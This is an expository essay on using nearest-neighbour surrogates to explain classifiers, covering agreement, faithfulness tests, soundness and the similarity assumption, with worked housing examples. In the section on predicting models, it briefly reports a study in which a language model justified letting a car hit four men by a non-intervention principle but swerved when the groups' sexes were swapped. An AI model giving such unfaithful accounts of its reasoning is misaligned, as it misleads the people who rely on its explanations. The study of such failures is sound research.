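# Nearest-neighbour surrogates as explanations of classifiers, and whether the similarity assumption justifies them

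## Classifiers, nearest neighbours and substitute models

Suppose a neural network trained on records of house sales labels a house "high value", and the owner asks why. The software responds by showing three houses from the training records with similar floor areas and numbers of bedrooms, all labelled "high value". This is a neighbour explanation, which accounts for a classifier's output by showing the training examples nearest to the input, with their labels. Researchers also call this case-based explanation or explanation by example. *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that does this for houses, with one table of the five most similar houses from the predicted class and another of the five most similar from the opposite class.

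The display is appealing because most owners can compare houses, while few could interpret a network's weights. But a neural network does not reach its label by comparing houses, so the display describes a procedure that the network did not use.

### What the classifier computes

The classifiers at issue here are discriminative. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, define a discriminative classifier as one that models p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, or learns a direct map from inputs to labels. A generative classifier models the joint probability p(x, y) of inputs and labels, and derives p(y|x) from it by Bayes' rule. A discriminative classifier can therefore separate expensive houses from cheap ones without modelling what houses are generally like.

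The simplest way to do so is a linear score. Each feature xᵢ of the input has a weight βᵢ, and the classifier computes

s(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ + θ

and outputs one label if s(x) is positive and the other if it is not. Logistic regression, the standard method of this type, converts the same score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training means choosing the weights and the constant θ so that the recorded labels of the training examples come out as probable as possible, or so that the classifier gets as few of them wrong as possible.

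A classifier with more than two labels computes a score for each one. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a four-pixel image with brightness values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog and ship scores, each computed with its own weights, are 437.9 and about 61, so the classifier outputs "dog". It computes the three scores from twelve weights, three constants and the four pixel values, without using any training images.

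The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. For a linear score with two features it is a straight line, which often can't separate the classes well enough. In one of the hard cases in the lecture, one class lies in the first and third quadrants of the plane, where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the other lies in the second and fourth, so no straight line separates them.

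A neural network gets round this by computing new features first. Its layers each apply a linear step followed by a simple non-linear one, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The vector of numbers that a layer computes from an input is the input's representation at that layer. For the quadrant problem a layer with four units suffices:

h = ( max(0, x₁+x₂), max(0, −x₁−x₂), max(0, x₁−x₂), max(0, x₂−x₁) )

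The linear score h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is then positive exactly when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The input (2, 3) has the representation (5, 0, 0, 1) and the score 4, while (2, −3) has the representation (0, 1, 5, 0) and the score −4. Real networks have many more layers and learn their weights from data, but their last step is still commonly a linear score on a representation.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

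A k-nearest-neighbour model, or k-NN model, works in an entirely different way. It stores every training example with its label, and given a new input it finds the k closest examples and outputs the majority label among them. With the two labels written as +1 and −1 and k odd, so that no tie can arise, *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) gives the rule as the sign of

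f(x) = Σ yₗ · 1{ ‖x − uₗ‖ ≤ dₖ(x) }

where the uₗ are the stored inputs, the yₗ their labels, and dₖ(x) the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 for examples within that distance and 0 for all others, so the sum just counts votes.

Suppose each house has two features, its floor area in units of 40 square metres and its number of bedrooms. The new house is at (3, 3). Suppose also that a linear classifier, trained on many sales, has ended up with the score s(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 5. It gives the new house a score of 1 and so the label "high". These are the five closest houses in the training records:

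| House | Features | Distance to (3, 3) | Recorded label | Linear classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 1.00 | high | high (score 2) |
| B | (2, 2) | 1.41 | low | low (score −1) |
| C | (5, 3) | 2.00 | low | high (score 3) |
| D | (1, 1) | 2.83 | low | low (score −3) |
| E | (6, 4) | 3.16 | high | high (score 5) |

With k = 3, the nearest neighbours are A, B and C. Their recorded labels add up to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the k-NN model outputs "low". With k = 1, only A counts and the output is "high". The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of k. Li and colleagues show a photograph next to three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original when distance is measured by the difference between pixels.

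For a k-NN model, a neighbour explanation is a record of the calculation. Anyone with the three houses, their labels and the distance can redo the vote, and correcting the label of house C from "low" to "high" would reverse the output. The same correction would not change the linear classifier unless someone retrained it. A k-NN model also has to store its training data, whereas a linear classifier stores only its learned parameters. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so a k-NN model has to store about 154 million numbers, while a linear classifier for the same task stores 30,730.

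### Surrogates

A surrogate is a second, supposedly more understandable model that stands in for the target model, the classifier whose outputs need explaining. Surrogates are usually decision trees or linear scores, but a k-NN model can also be used. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, survey systems that pair a neural network with a case-retrieval system over the same data and use the retrieved cases to explain the network's predictions.

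Some surrogates approximate a classifier across all inputs. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, describes how to build one by training a network, using it to label the training inputs, and fitting a small decision tree to those labels instead of the original ones. But a tree small enough to read may approximate the network badly. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, cite a 1998 result by Pedro Domingos in which an explanatory model kept only 60% of the improvement gained by combining many classifiers.

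Other surrogates cover only the region around one input, where even a complicated decision boundary may be nearly straight. The method creates many slightly altered copies of the input, gets the target model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) still describes the problem this way and names LIME, which fits a linear model, as the popular example. In LIME, according to Adhikari and colleagues, a copy at distance D has the weight e^(−D²/σ²), with σ fixed at 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With two features, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.41 and a copy at distance 2 a weight of 0.03. The fitted coefficients show which features mattered near this input and hold only for it.

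A k-NN surrogate is partly global and partly local. It gives an answer for every possible input, as a tree does, using one set of stored examples and one distance, but each answer draws on only k examples. If the distance changes from input to input, as it does in some of the systems below, the surrogate is fully local.

### Which labels the stored examples carry

Anyone building a k-NN surrogate must choose whether to store each training input uₗ with yₗ, the label recorded as true in the training data, or with f(uₗ), the target model's output. Much of the argument about neighbour explanations depends on this choice, and published systems differ. Adhikari and colleagues write out both sets of labels and use the model's outputs. The system in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) retrieves the stored transactions most similar to the one that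 raised an alert and colours each by its true class.

In the housing table, the surrogate's output depends on which labels it uses. With the recorded labels, the three nearest houses vote "low", while the linear classifier outputs "high". With the classifier's own outputs as labels, the votes are 1 − 1 + 1 = +1, so the surrogate also outputs "high". The results differ because the classifier misclassifies house C. In general, the two sets of labels differ exactly on the training examples that the target model misclassifies, so the two surrogates are identical for a network that fits its training data perfectly.

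Where the two surrogates differ, they model different things. A surrogate that uses recorded labels is a second model of the houses themselves. It shares only its data with the target model, and when the two disagree, either may be right. A surrogate that uses the target model's outputs is a model of that model. Such a surrogate can match its target closely and still be less accurate about the real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs matches the network with a score of 0.9186 but predicts the actual costs less well than the network does.

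Labelling the neighbours with the classifier's own outputs can hide its errors. If a classifier overvalued every large house near a motorway, all three neighbours would be labelled "high value", and their agreement would look like support for the prediction, though it only repeated the error. Recorded labels would reveal the mistake. They can also reveal a fault in the data. Keane and Kenny show a network that labels an image of the digit 6 as "0", and the image's nearest neighbours are training images that look like 6s but have the recorded label "0". If the display had shown only the network's outputs for those images, a viewer could not have told whether the fault lay in the network or in the records. But recorded labels do not directly show what the target model does with the neighbours, and the explanation is supposed to explain that model.

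### Where the method came from

The idea of explaining one kind of model with cases found by another dates from about 1999. In *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed using the trained model, a neural network or a decision tree, as the measure of distance. For a network, the method compares the hidden-layer values for the new case with those for every training case, and picks the training cases at the smallest Euclidean distance. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia. Keane and Kenny note that the 1999 paper contains no detailed results or user trials.

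A group in South Korea had much the same idea at about the same time, but measured distance on the original features and used the network only to estimate each feature's importance. In one version they set a feature to zero, measured how much the network's output changed, and averaged the change over the training set. This gives each feature a single weight for all inputs.

Nugent and Cunningham objected that a feature may be important in one region and irrelevant in another, so they made the weights local. Their system creates artificial cases by changing the new case one feature at a time, either adding noise to a number or swapping one category for another, and the black box predicts a value for each. The system then fits a linear model to these cases, weighted towards the original case, and uses the size of each coefficient as that feature's weight in a nearest-neighbour search through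 the real training data. Adhikari and colleagues, who later used a similar method, illustrate why features need weights with a house classifier that uses floor area and ignores age. For that classifier, a house of the same size but a different age is a close match, though plain Euclidean distance may put it far away.

The 2005 paper demonstrates the method on blood alcohol, which is a quantity rather than a class. The network predicted a level of 26 for a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The retrieved case was a man of 70 kg who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a recorded level of 21. A short text generated from the linear model attributed the difference to the longer duration and the smaller amount. For a man who had drunk nothing, the system found that only the amount mattered. This is obviously right, and a single set of weights for all inputs would have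 missed it. The system uses both kinds of label, with the network's outputs for the artificial cases and a measured value for the real case it displays.

Nugent and Cunningham found their three worked examples convincing. They believed that cases avoid the trade-off that affects trees, because a retrieved case is equally easy to read however complicated the model is. They are right about readability, but a readable case may still represent the model poorly. Because the explanation looks the same for simple and complicated models, it gives readers no way to notice when it fails.

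The neighbours shown are real and are similar to the input under the chosen distance, but the target model used none of them when it computed its answer. All the training examples together shaped its weights, and the resulting formula, which turns floor area and bedrooms into a score, has no term for house A. "High value, because these three similar houses are high value" describes how a k-NN model would have reached the label, not how the network did. It is still unsettled whether such a statement can be faithful to the network in some useful sense, and whether the assumption that similar inputs tend to have the same label is enough to make it so.

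## What a faithful substitute would have to get right

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Taken literally, the definition rules out a k-NN surrogate for any classifier that doesn't count votes among stored examples. People who use such surrogates usually mean one of three weaker claims.

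The weakest claim is that the surrogate gives the same labels as the target model. A stronger claim is that both models' labels depend on the same features in the same way, so the surrogate also predicts what the target model does when somebody changes the input. A third claim is that the examples shown helped to produce the target model's output. The first claim can be true without the second, and both can be true even if the examples shown had no effect on the target model's output.

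### Agreement

For a target model f, a surrogate g and n inputs,

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1{ f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) }

where the sum counts the inputs that get the same label from both models. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses this formula, under the name "surrogate fidelity", to score small decision trees. If the surrogate and a network give the same label to 188 of 200 houses, agreement is 0.94. The recorded labels play no part in the calculation.

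A k-NN surrogate with k = 1 that stores the target model's outputs has an agreement of 1.00 on its stored examples, because each one is its own nearest neighbour, so only new inputs give an informative figure. Agreement can also be misleading when a label is rare. If the network labels 190 of the 200 houses "low", a surrogate that outputs "low" for everything has an agreement of 0.95. As a remedy, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists computing agreement separately for each class in its catalogue of evaluation methods. Here that gives 1.00 for "low" and 0 for "high".

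Agreement also varies with the size of the region. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear surrogates around a single input, sampling from circles of different sizes. Smaller circles generally gave a closer match, but the first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Whether that feature appeared to count for or against the label therefore depended on the size of the circle.

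A surrogate can match a network closely and still predict real outcomes less accurately. In the insurance example from *Faithful to What?*, the closely matching linear surrogate scored only 0.67 against the actual costs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the network scored 0.87. A model of the same linear form fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. If the network had predicted the average cost correctly for every type of customer, then with plenty of data a linear model fitted to its predictions would be the same as one fitted to the costs. The surrogate therefore probably did worse because it copied some of the network's systematic errors.

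The same paper reports a test on Californian house prices, with a network trained on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's agreement with the network was roughly 0.65 both in that range and among the richest 10%. Its typical error in predicting prices was larger than the network's in the middle range but smaller among the richest, whom the network's training data had excluded. Both experiments use linear surrogates and numerical predictions, but a k-NN surrogate that stores a network's outputs would also copy its mistakes. Copying mistakes is not a defect in an explanation of the network, but it means that high agreement is not evidence that the neighbours show how house prices work.

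### Same labels, different reasons

Suppose each house has two features, floor area x₁ and number of bedrooms x₂, both measured from the average, so negative means below average. Suppose also that the two have the same sign in every recorded sale, because large houses have many bedrooms and small houses have few. Model A uses only x₁ and outputs "high" if it is positive. Model B does the same with x₂. The two models give the same label to every house in the records and to every new house that follows the pattern, so training on these records could produce either.

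A k-NN surrogate for Model A stores the recorded houses with Model A's outputs, and a surrogate for Model B stores them with Model B's. Since the outputs are the same, so are the surrogates. Here is a small set of stored houses:

| Stored house | Output of both models | Distance to (2, 2) | Distance to (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | high | 1.00 | 4.12 |
| (2, 1) | high | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| (3, 3) | high | 1.41 | 5.10 |
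| (−1, −1) | low | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| (−1, −3) | low | 5.83 | 3.16 |
| (−3, −2) | low | 6.40 | 5.00 |

For a new house at (2, 2), the three nearest neighbours are all "high", and both models output "high". If the owner merges several small bedrooms into one, the house moves to (2, −2), where Model A still outputs "high" but Model B outputs "low". The surrogate's k was chosen without reference to either model. With k = 3 the surrogate outputs "low", matching Model B, and with k = 1 it outputs "high", matching Model A.

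No choice of k or of distance on the raw features would help. Any explanation worked out from these houses and outputs alone is the same for both models, so it can't give the reasons of both. Telling the models apart requires querying them on houses that break the pattern, as LIME does with its altered copies, or looking inside them, for instance by measuring distance on their own representations.

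The example also counts against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind many tests of faithfulness: that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. But Models A and B make the same predictions on the recorded houses, and a good method has to explain them differently, so it would fail the test. The k-NN surrogate passes because it gives both models the same explanation. The assumption could be kept by requiring the same predictions on every conceivable input, which Models A and B don't make, but agreement on ordinary houses could never show that two models meet this requirement. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption as one that other researchers rely on, and don't take a position on whether it is right.

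A difference that never shows up in real houses doesn't matter for sorting ordinary listings. But it can matter to an owner who asks what would change the label, because that question is about a house that may not fit the pattern. It can also matter later, since builders may start putting up large houses with few bedrooms.

### Predicting the model on related inputs

A recent proposal turns this into a test. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, an observer who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs. The observer sees an input, the model's answer and a second, slightly different input, and predicts the model's answer to that one, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

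gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the observer got every prediction right with the explanation, and a negative score means the explanation misled the observer. The baseline is essential because an observer can often guess, without the explanation, that a small change won't alter the answer.

Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 language models that explained their own answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models, including four of the 18, served as observers. The second input was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. For one of the models, Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, closing 36% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across all 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations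 led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men, citing a principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups.

These explanations were verbal, but the same test can be applied to neighbours. An observer who is given the same neighbours for Model A and Model B has no reason to predict different labels at (2, −2), and so gets one model right and the other wrong. Accuracy over the pair is 50% with or without the neighbours, so the gain is zero.

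Two features of the study limit what a good score would mean for neighbours. Mayne and colleagues took their related inputs from real records to avoid implausible cases, such as medically absurd patients. No house in the housing records has values with opposite signs, so the test would never include (2, −2), and the neighbours could do well for both models. They also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations achieved gains of 28% to 33%, about 2 to 4 percentage points below the models' own, so most of the benefit didn't depend on access to the model under study. An account of what usually matters in heart disease helps to predict any model that diagnoses it reasonably well. Neighbours with recorded labels could help in the same way, by informing the observer about houses.

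### Examples that made no difference

A surrogate that matches its target's prediction on every possible input may still cite examples that had no influence on the target. Suppose a classifier uses only floor area and sets its threshold halfway between the largest "low" house and the smallest "high" house in its training data. If the "low" houses have 60 and 90 square metres and the "high" houses have 110, 150, 155 and 160, the threshold is 100.

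A k-NN surrogate with k = 1 on the same six houses also switches from "low" to "high" at 100 square metres, because the nearest house changes there from the one of 90 to the one of 110. Except for the tie at exactly 100, the surrogate and the classifier give the same label for every floor area, so changing the floor area of the house being classified affects both alike. For a new house of 154 square metres, the surrogate cites the house of 155. But if someone deletes that house, or even all three houses of 150, 155 and 160, and retrains the classifier, the threshold is still 100. The houses of 90 and 110 fixed the threshold, and the explanation shows neither. Support vector machines, a standard family of classifiers, place their boundaries by a similar principle in many dimensions, so the problem is not limited to this example.

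A training example can also contribute to a prediction without agreeing with it, as when it has shaped the target model's weights but its recorded label votes for a different class in the surrogate. Comparing the surrogate's outputs with the target model's can't show whether the cited examples contributed. That requires removing them and retraining the target model, or estimating what would happen.

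### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) uses a separate pair of terms, soundness and completeness, to describe how an explanation can fall short. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it says is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the system.

Their study used a music recommender with two stages. A k-NN stage found the 15 listeners most similar to the user and picked artists from their favourites, then 100 decision trees voted on individual songs. Some participants saw only five of the 15 listeners, which made the explanation less complete, although the recommender had used every listener shown. Others saw a single-feature tree that the researchers had fitted to the output of the 100 trees. This explanation was less sound because the recommender never used that tree.

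Neighbours shown for a neural network look like the list of listeners, but they have the same status as the single-feature tree. Showing more of them describes the surrogate more fully but does not make the explanation any sounder. Soundness depends more on the wording. "The network labels this house 'high' because these three houses are 'high'" is unsound, but "These are the three most similar houses in the records, and the network labels all of them 'high'" is sound whenever it is true of the network. The second statement is still very incomplete, because it holds for both Model A and Model B and omits which feature each of them uses.

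Readers may not notice either fault. Kulesza and colleagues asked their 17 participants to rate separately how accurate the explanations were and whether they included everything important. The two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Participants who had seen the unsound but complete version trusted it least, yet even they rated it slightly more sound than complete. Each group had only four or five people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They give a different reason for the rule, which is that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

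### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Some tests need no human judges. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose one that applies directly to neighbours, which they call consistency. Inputs that get the same explanation should get the same output from the target model. Suppose one stored house is the nearest neighbour of ten new houses, and the target model labels eight of them "high" and two "low". The group's consistency is the probability that two random draws from the ten, with repeats allowed, have the same label, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the stored house is labelled "high", a surrogate with k = 1 agrees with the target on eight of the ten, or 0.80. If it is labelled "low", agreement falls to 0.20 but consistency is still 0.68.

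Consistency is hard to measure when explanations rarely repeat. There are about 2.6 × 10²¹ ways to choose five neighbours from 50,000 images, so most new images would get a set of their own. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly consistent method from one with a consistency score of 0.5. The score also depends on the population sampled. When they split a census dataset into two populations with different shares of high earners, a different explanation method scored best in each.

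Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. They rewrite eight published tests in a common form, in which each test specifies which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method divides the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit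 use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

Which notice is more faithful depends on whether a "reason" means a share of the responsibility or something worth changing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation must always be accurate about the model, but that only the explanation's use can settle what it asserts. They analyse explanations that score or select features, and they keep the model fixed. Agreement and shared reasons fit their scheme, and differ mainly in whether the comparison uses unaltered or altered inputs. Contribution does not fit, because testing it means changing the training data and therefore the model.

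Showing someone three similar houses doesn't specify what is being claimed about the network's valuation, and different users need different claims to be true. A company that wants to replace a slow network with a faster copy only needs the copy's valuations to match the network's. An owner deciding whether to merge two bedrooms needs a surrogate that values houses for the same reasons as the network. An engineer looking for the faulty record behind a wrong valuation needs the examples that contributed to that valuation.

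## The assumption that similar inputs have similar labels

The usual argument for showing an owner three similar houses assumes that houses close to each other under the chosen distance tend to have the same label. This similarity assumption relates inputs to their true labels, and does not imply that a network's outputs also change gradually from one house to the next. Researchers have defined "close" and "tend to" precisely in several ways. Some definitions are so strict that hardly any data satisfy them, and others are so weak that they guarantee nothing about a particular set of stored examples.

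### The similarity profile

Case-based reasoning, the branch of AI that solves new problems by reusing solutions to old ones, rests on the hypothesis that similar problems have similar solutions. Hüllermeier introduced the similarity profile in *Toward a Probabilistic Formalization of Case-Based Inference* (1999) to make this hypothesis exact, and later developed the profile into a method of prediction in *Credible Case-Based Inference Using Similarity Profiles*.

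The method scores the similarity of two problems from 0 to 1, and does the same for two solutions. On the strictest reading of the hypothesis, any two solutions are at least as similar as the problems they solve. Few real applications satisfy this, so Hüllermeier replaces it with a function that records how similar the solutions are in the worst case:

ζ(α) = inf { sim(λₓ, λᵧ) : sim(x, y) = α }

Here λₓ is the solution to problem x, and "inf" means the lowest value among all pairs of problems whose similarity is exactly α.

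Suppose the solutions are house prices, and the similarity of two prices falls linearly from 1 when they are equal to 0 when they are £500,000 apart. If ζ(0.9) = 0.8, then by the definition of ζ, two houses with a similarity of 0.9 differ in price by at most £100,000. If a stored house with a similarity of 0.9 to the new one sold for £300,000, the new house's price must be between £200,000 and £400,000. If a second, equally similar house sold for £380,000, the price must also be between £280,000 and £480,000. Together, these limits put the price between £280,000 and £400,000, and it may differ from the price of every stored house.

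In practice nobody knows ζ, so Hüllermeier estimates it by dividing the similarity scale into m intervals and taking the lowest similarity of solutions seen in each. The estimate is usually too high, because there may be unrecorded pairs whose solutions are less similar. But if the n stored cases and the new one come independently from the same distribution, the predicted range misses the true solution with a probability of at most 2m/(n + 1). With 5 intervals and 25 cases this bound is 38%, but in 1,000 simulated runs the range missed only a little over 10% of the time. The bound holds for any measure of similarity, and a poor measure makes the ranges wider but not less reliable.

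Class labels don't allow for degrees in this way. Two labels are either the same, with a similarity of 1, or different, with a similarity of 0, so ζ(α) is 1 if every pair at similarity α shares a label and 0 if even one pair does not. Suppose a million pairs of houses have a similarity of 0.9 and all but one of them share a label. That one pair makes ζ(0.9) = 0, just as it would be if half the pairs disagreed. If a new house has a similarity of 0.9 to a stored house labelled "high", the profile can't rule out any label for the new house, because every label is at least 0-similar to "high".

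Outliers also cause trouble with numerical solutions. In a standard dataset on the fuel consumption of 392 cars, a fairly small number of odd pairs lowered the whole profile. One of Hüllermeier's remedies is to give each stored case its own profile, so that an untypical car doesn't weaken the conclusions drawn from typical ones. A Pontiac Catalina had a much stronger profile than a Mazda GLC. With class labels, a house deep inside its class could keep a profile of 1 for its close neighbours even if houses near the boundary could not.

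His other remedy is probabilistic. It replaces the lowest similarity with a level that, for example, 95% of pairs reach. If we make the simplifying assumption that the k neighbours err independently, the prediction is correct with probability 0.95ᵏ, or 77% for five neighbours. Hüllermeier found that this underestimated the true figure in almost every application. For class labels, the only information at a given α is the probability that two inputs of that similarity share a label, which gives "tend to" an exact meaning.

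### Similar probabilities

Statisticians usually apply the assumption to the probabilities of the labels. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the positive label, here "high". If η(x) = 0.9, nine out of ten houses with the features x are "high". The best classifier outputs whichever label is more probable, so at x it is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Averaged over all inputs, this gives R*, the lowest error rate that any classifier using these features can achieve.

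A weak version of the assumption is that η is continuous, so that η(x′) approaches η(x) as x′ approaches x. It gives no indication of how close is close enough. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 what follows from it for a k-NN model with k = 1. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, give the result as

expected error → E[ 2η(x)(1 − η(x)) ] ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

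as the number of stored examples grows. The reason is that the nearest neighbour eventually lies almost at x itself, so its label is positive with a probability of almost η(x), independently of the label of x. The two labels then differ with probability η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η.

If R* is 5%, the upper limit is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. The error reaches this limit when every house carries the same 5% risk. If instead 10% of houses are equally likely to have either label (η = 0.5) and the labels of the rest are certain, R* is still 5%, but the nearest-neighbour error also tends to 5%. When each owner is shown one neighbour with its recorded label, this error is the share of owners who see a label that differs from the true label of their own house.

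The result requires that the stored examples and new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the number of stored examples grows without limit. Every possible input must either be a point where η is continuous or have a positive probability of its own. Under the same conditions, a k-NN model reaches R* itself if k grows with the number of examples n, but more slowly than n. Charles Stone later proved a version for Euclidean space that doesn't require η to be continuous.

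With unlimited data, then, the similarity assumption is hardly needed. Yet Gadat, Klein and Marteau (2014), in *Classification with the Nearest Neighbor Rule in General Finite Dimensional Spaces*, treat it as well known that no reliable prediction is possible without assumptions about the distribution. The two statements are compatible because Stone's theorem doesn't specify how many examples are enough. For some distributions ten thousand would do, and for others a billion would not. Anyone with a fixed set of records needs a stronger assumption, and the standard one is Hölder smoothness:

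|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)ᵃ

where d is the distance and L and a are positive constants. With a = 1 and L = 0.1, two houses one unit apart differ by at most 0.1 in their probability of being "high". If the average of η over neighbours within one unit is 0.8, then η at the new house is at least 0.7, and "high" is the better guess.

However, we observe only the neighbours' labels, not the value of η at each neighbour. The average of 25 labels typically differs from the average probability by up to 0.1, and the average of 100 labels by up to 0.05. Using more neighbours reduces this error, but the added neighbours lie further from the input, where η may differ more from its value at the input. A guarantee for a k-NN model has to balance these two sources of error.

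Gadat and colleagues set a = 1 and add two conditions. η must be near ½ for only a few inputs, because small errors there change the output, and the data must not be too thin around any input. They prove that if the features have no upper or lower limits, no rate of improvement can be guaranteed without some assumption about how the data thin out at the extremes.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta object that distance is the wrong yardstick for a k-NN model. The k nearest neighbours are the examples in a ball around x that holds a share of about k/n of the population, however large or small that ball is. In a city it may cover tiny differences between houses, and in the countryside very large ones. Their own condition is

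|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L · μ(B(x, d(x, x′)))ᵃ

where μ(B) is the share of the population closer to x than x′ is. With 10,000 stored houses, the ten nearest neighbours lie roughly within the closest 0.1%. If a = 1 and L = 50, their probabilities differ from that of the new house by at most about 0.05, in the city and in the countryside alike. Unlike a condition on distance, this one also suits features that take only separate values, such as the number of bedrooms.

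Neither condition covers a label that flips exactly at 100 square metres, with houses right up to the threshold on both sides, because η then jumps from 0 to 1 between houses that can be arbitrarily close in size. A k-NN model still works well in this case. If 1,000 stored houses have floor areas spread evenly between 50 and 150 square metres, the 11 nearest neighbours span about 1.1 square metres, so only houses within about half a square metre of the threshold have any neighbours from the other side.

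For such cases Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove a more general bound. The share of inputs on which a k-NN model differs from the best classifier is at most the share in an "effective boundary", plus a term that can be made as small as one likes. The effective boundary contains the inputs whose neighbourhood doesn't have a clear enough majority for the right label. Outside it, η can be arbitrarily irregular without affecting the bound.

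### Equal probabilities, unequal labels

Suppose η = 0.6 for every house. Then η is as smooth as a function can be, since L can be 0. Yet two neighbours share a label with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 for two fair coin tosses. A k-NN model with k = 1 is wrong 48% of the time, while a classifier that always outputs "high" is wrong 40% of the time. The table lists these figures for other constant values of η.

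| η everywhere | Two neighbours share a label | Three neighbours vote for the less probable label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 52% | 35% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 0.7% |

A larger k makes the vote more reliable but not the individual neighbours. At η = 0.6, a vote among 101 neighbours is "high" about 98% of the time, though each neighbour still has a 40% probability of being "low". Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove that when η is smooth in their sense and stays at least a fixed distance from ½, the k-NN model's disagreement with the best classifier shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, provided k grows in proportion to that number. This strong guarantee about a large vote gives little support to a display of three houses, whose labels in this example would all match only 28% of the time.

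We can easily measure how often neighbours share a label in real data. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted label mismatches between examples and their ten nearest neighbours in 50 datasets. For the six datasets below, they standardised the features and used Euclidean distance.

| Dataset | Features | Labels | Neighbours with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
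| Handwritten digits, pen movements | 16 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Handwritten digits, scanned | 64 | 10 | 4.4% |
| Breast tumours | 9 | 2 | 5.2% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 2 | 32.2% |
| Types of glass | 9 | 7 | 41.4% |
| Abalone | 8 | 29 | 80.4% |

With ten equally common digits, 90% of random pairs would differ, so 1.4% is impressively low. With two labels, at most half of random pairs can differ, so the 32% for diabetes is only a modest improvement on chance. The abalone labels are ages, so a neighbour one year older counts as a complete mismatch. The similarity assumption therefore ranges from very nearly true to barely true across datasets, but a neighbour explanation looks the same regardless.

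### Units and scales

All these results take the distance between inputs as given. Suppose each house has two features, its distance from the nearest station in kilometres and its age in years, and its label is negative if it is more than 2 km from the station and positive otherwise. The new house has features (1, 50), so its true label is positive. The records contain two houses, A = (1.1, 90), labelled positive, and B = (3, 51), labelled negative.

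| How the features are measured | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres and years | 40.00 | 2.24 | B (wrong label) |
| Kilometres and centuries | 0.41 | 2.00 | A (right label) |
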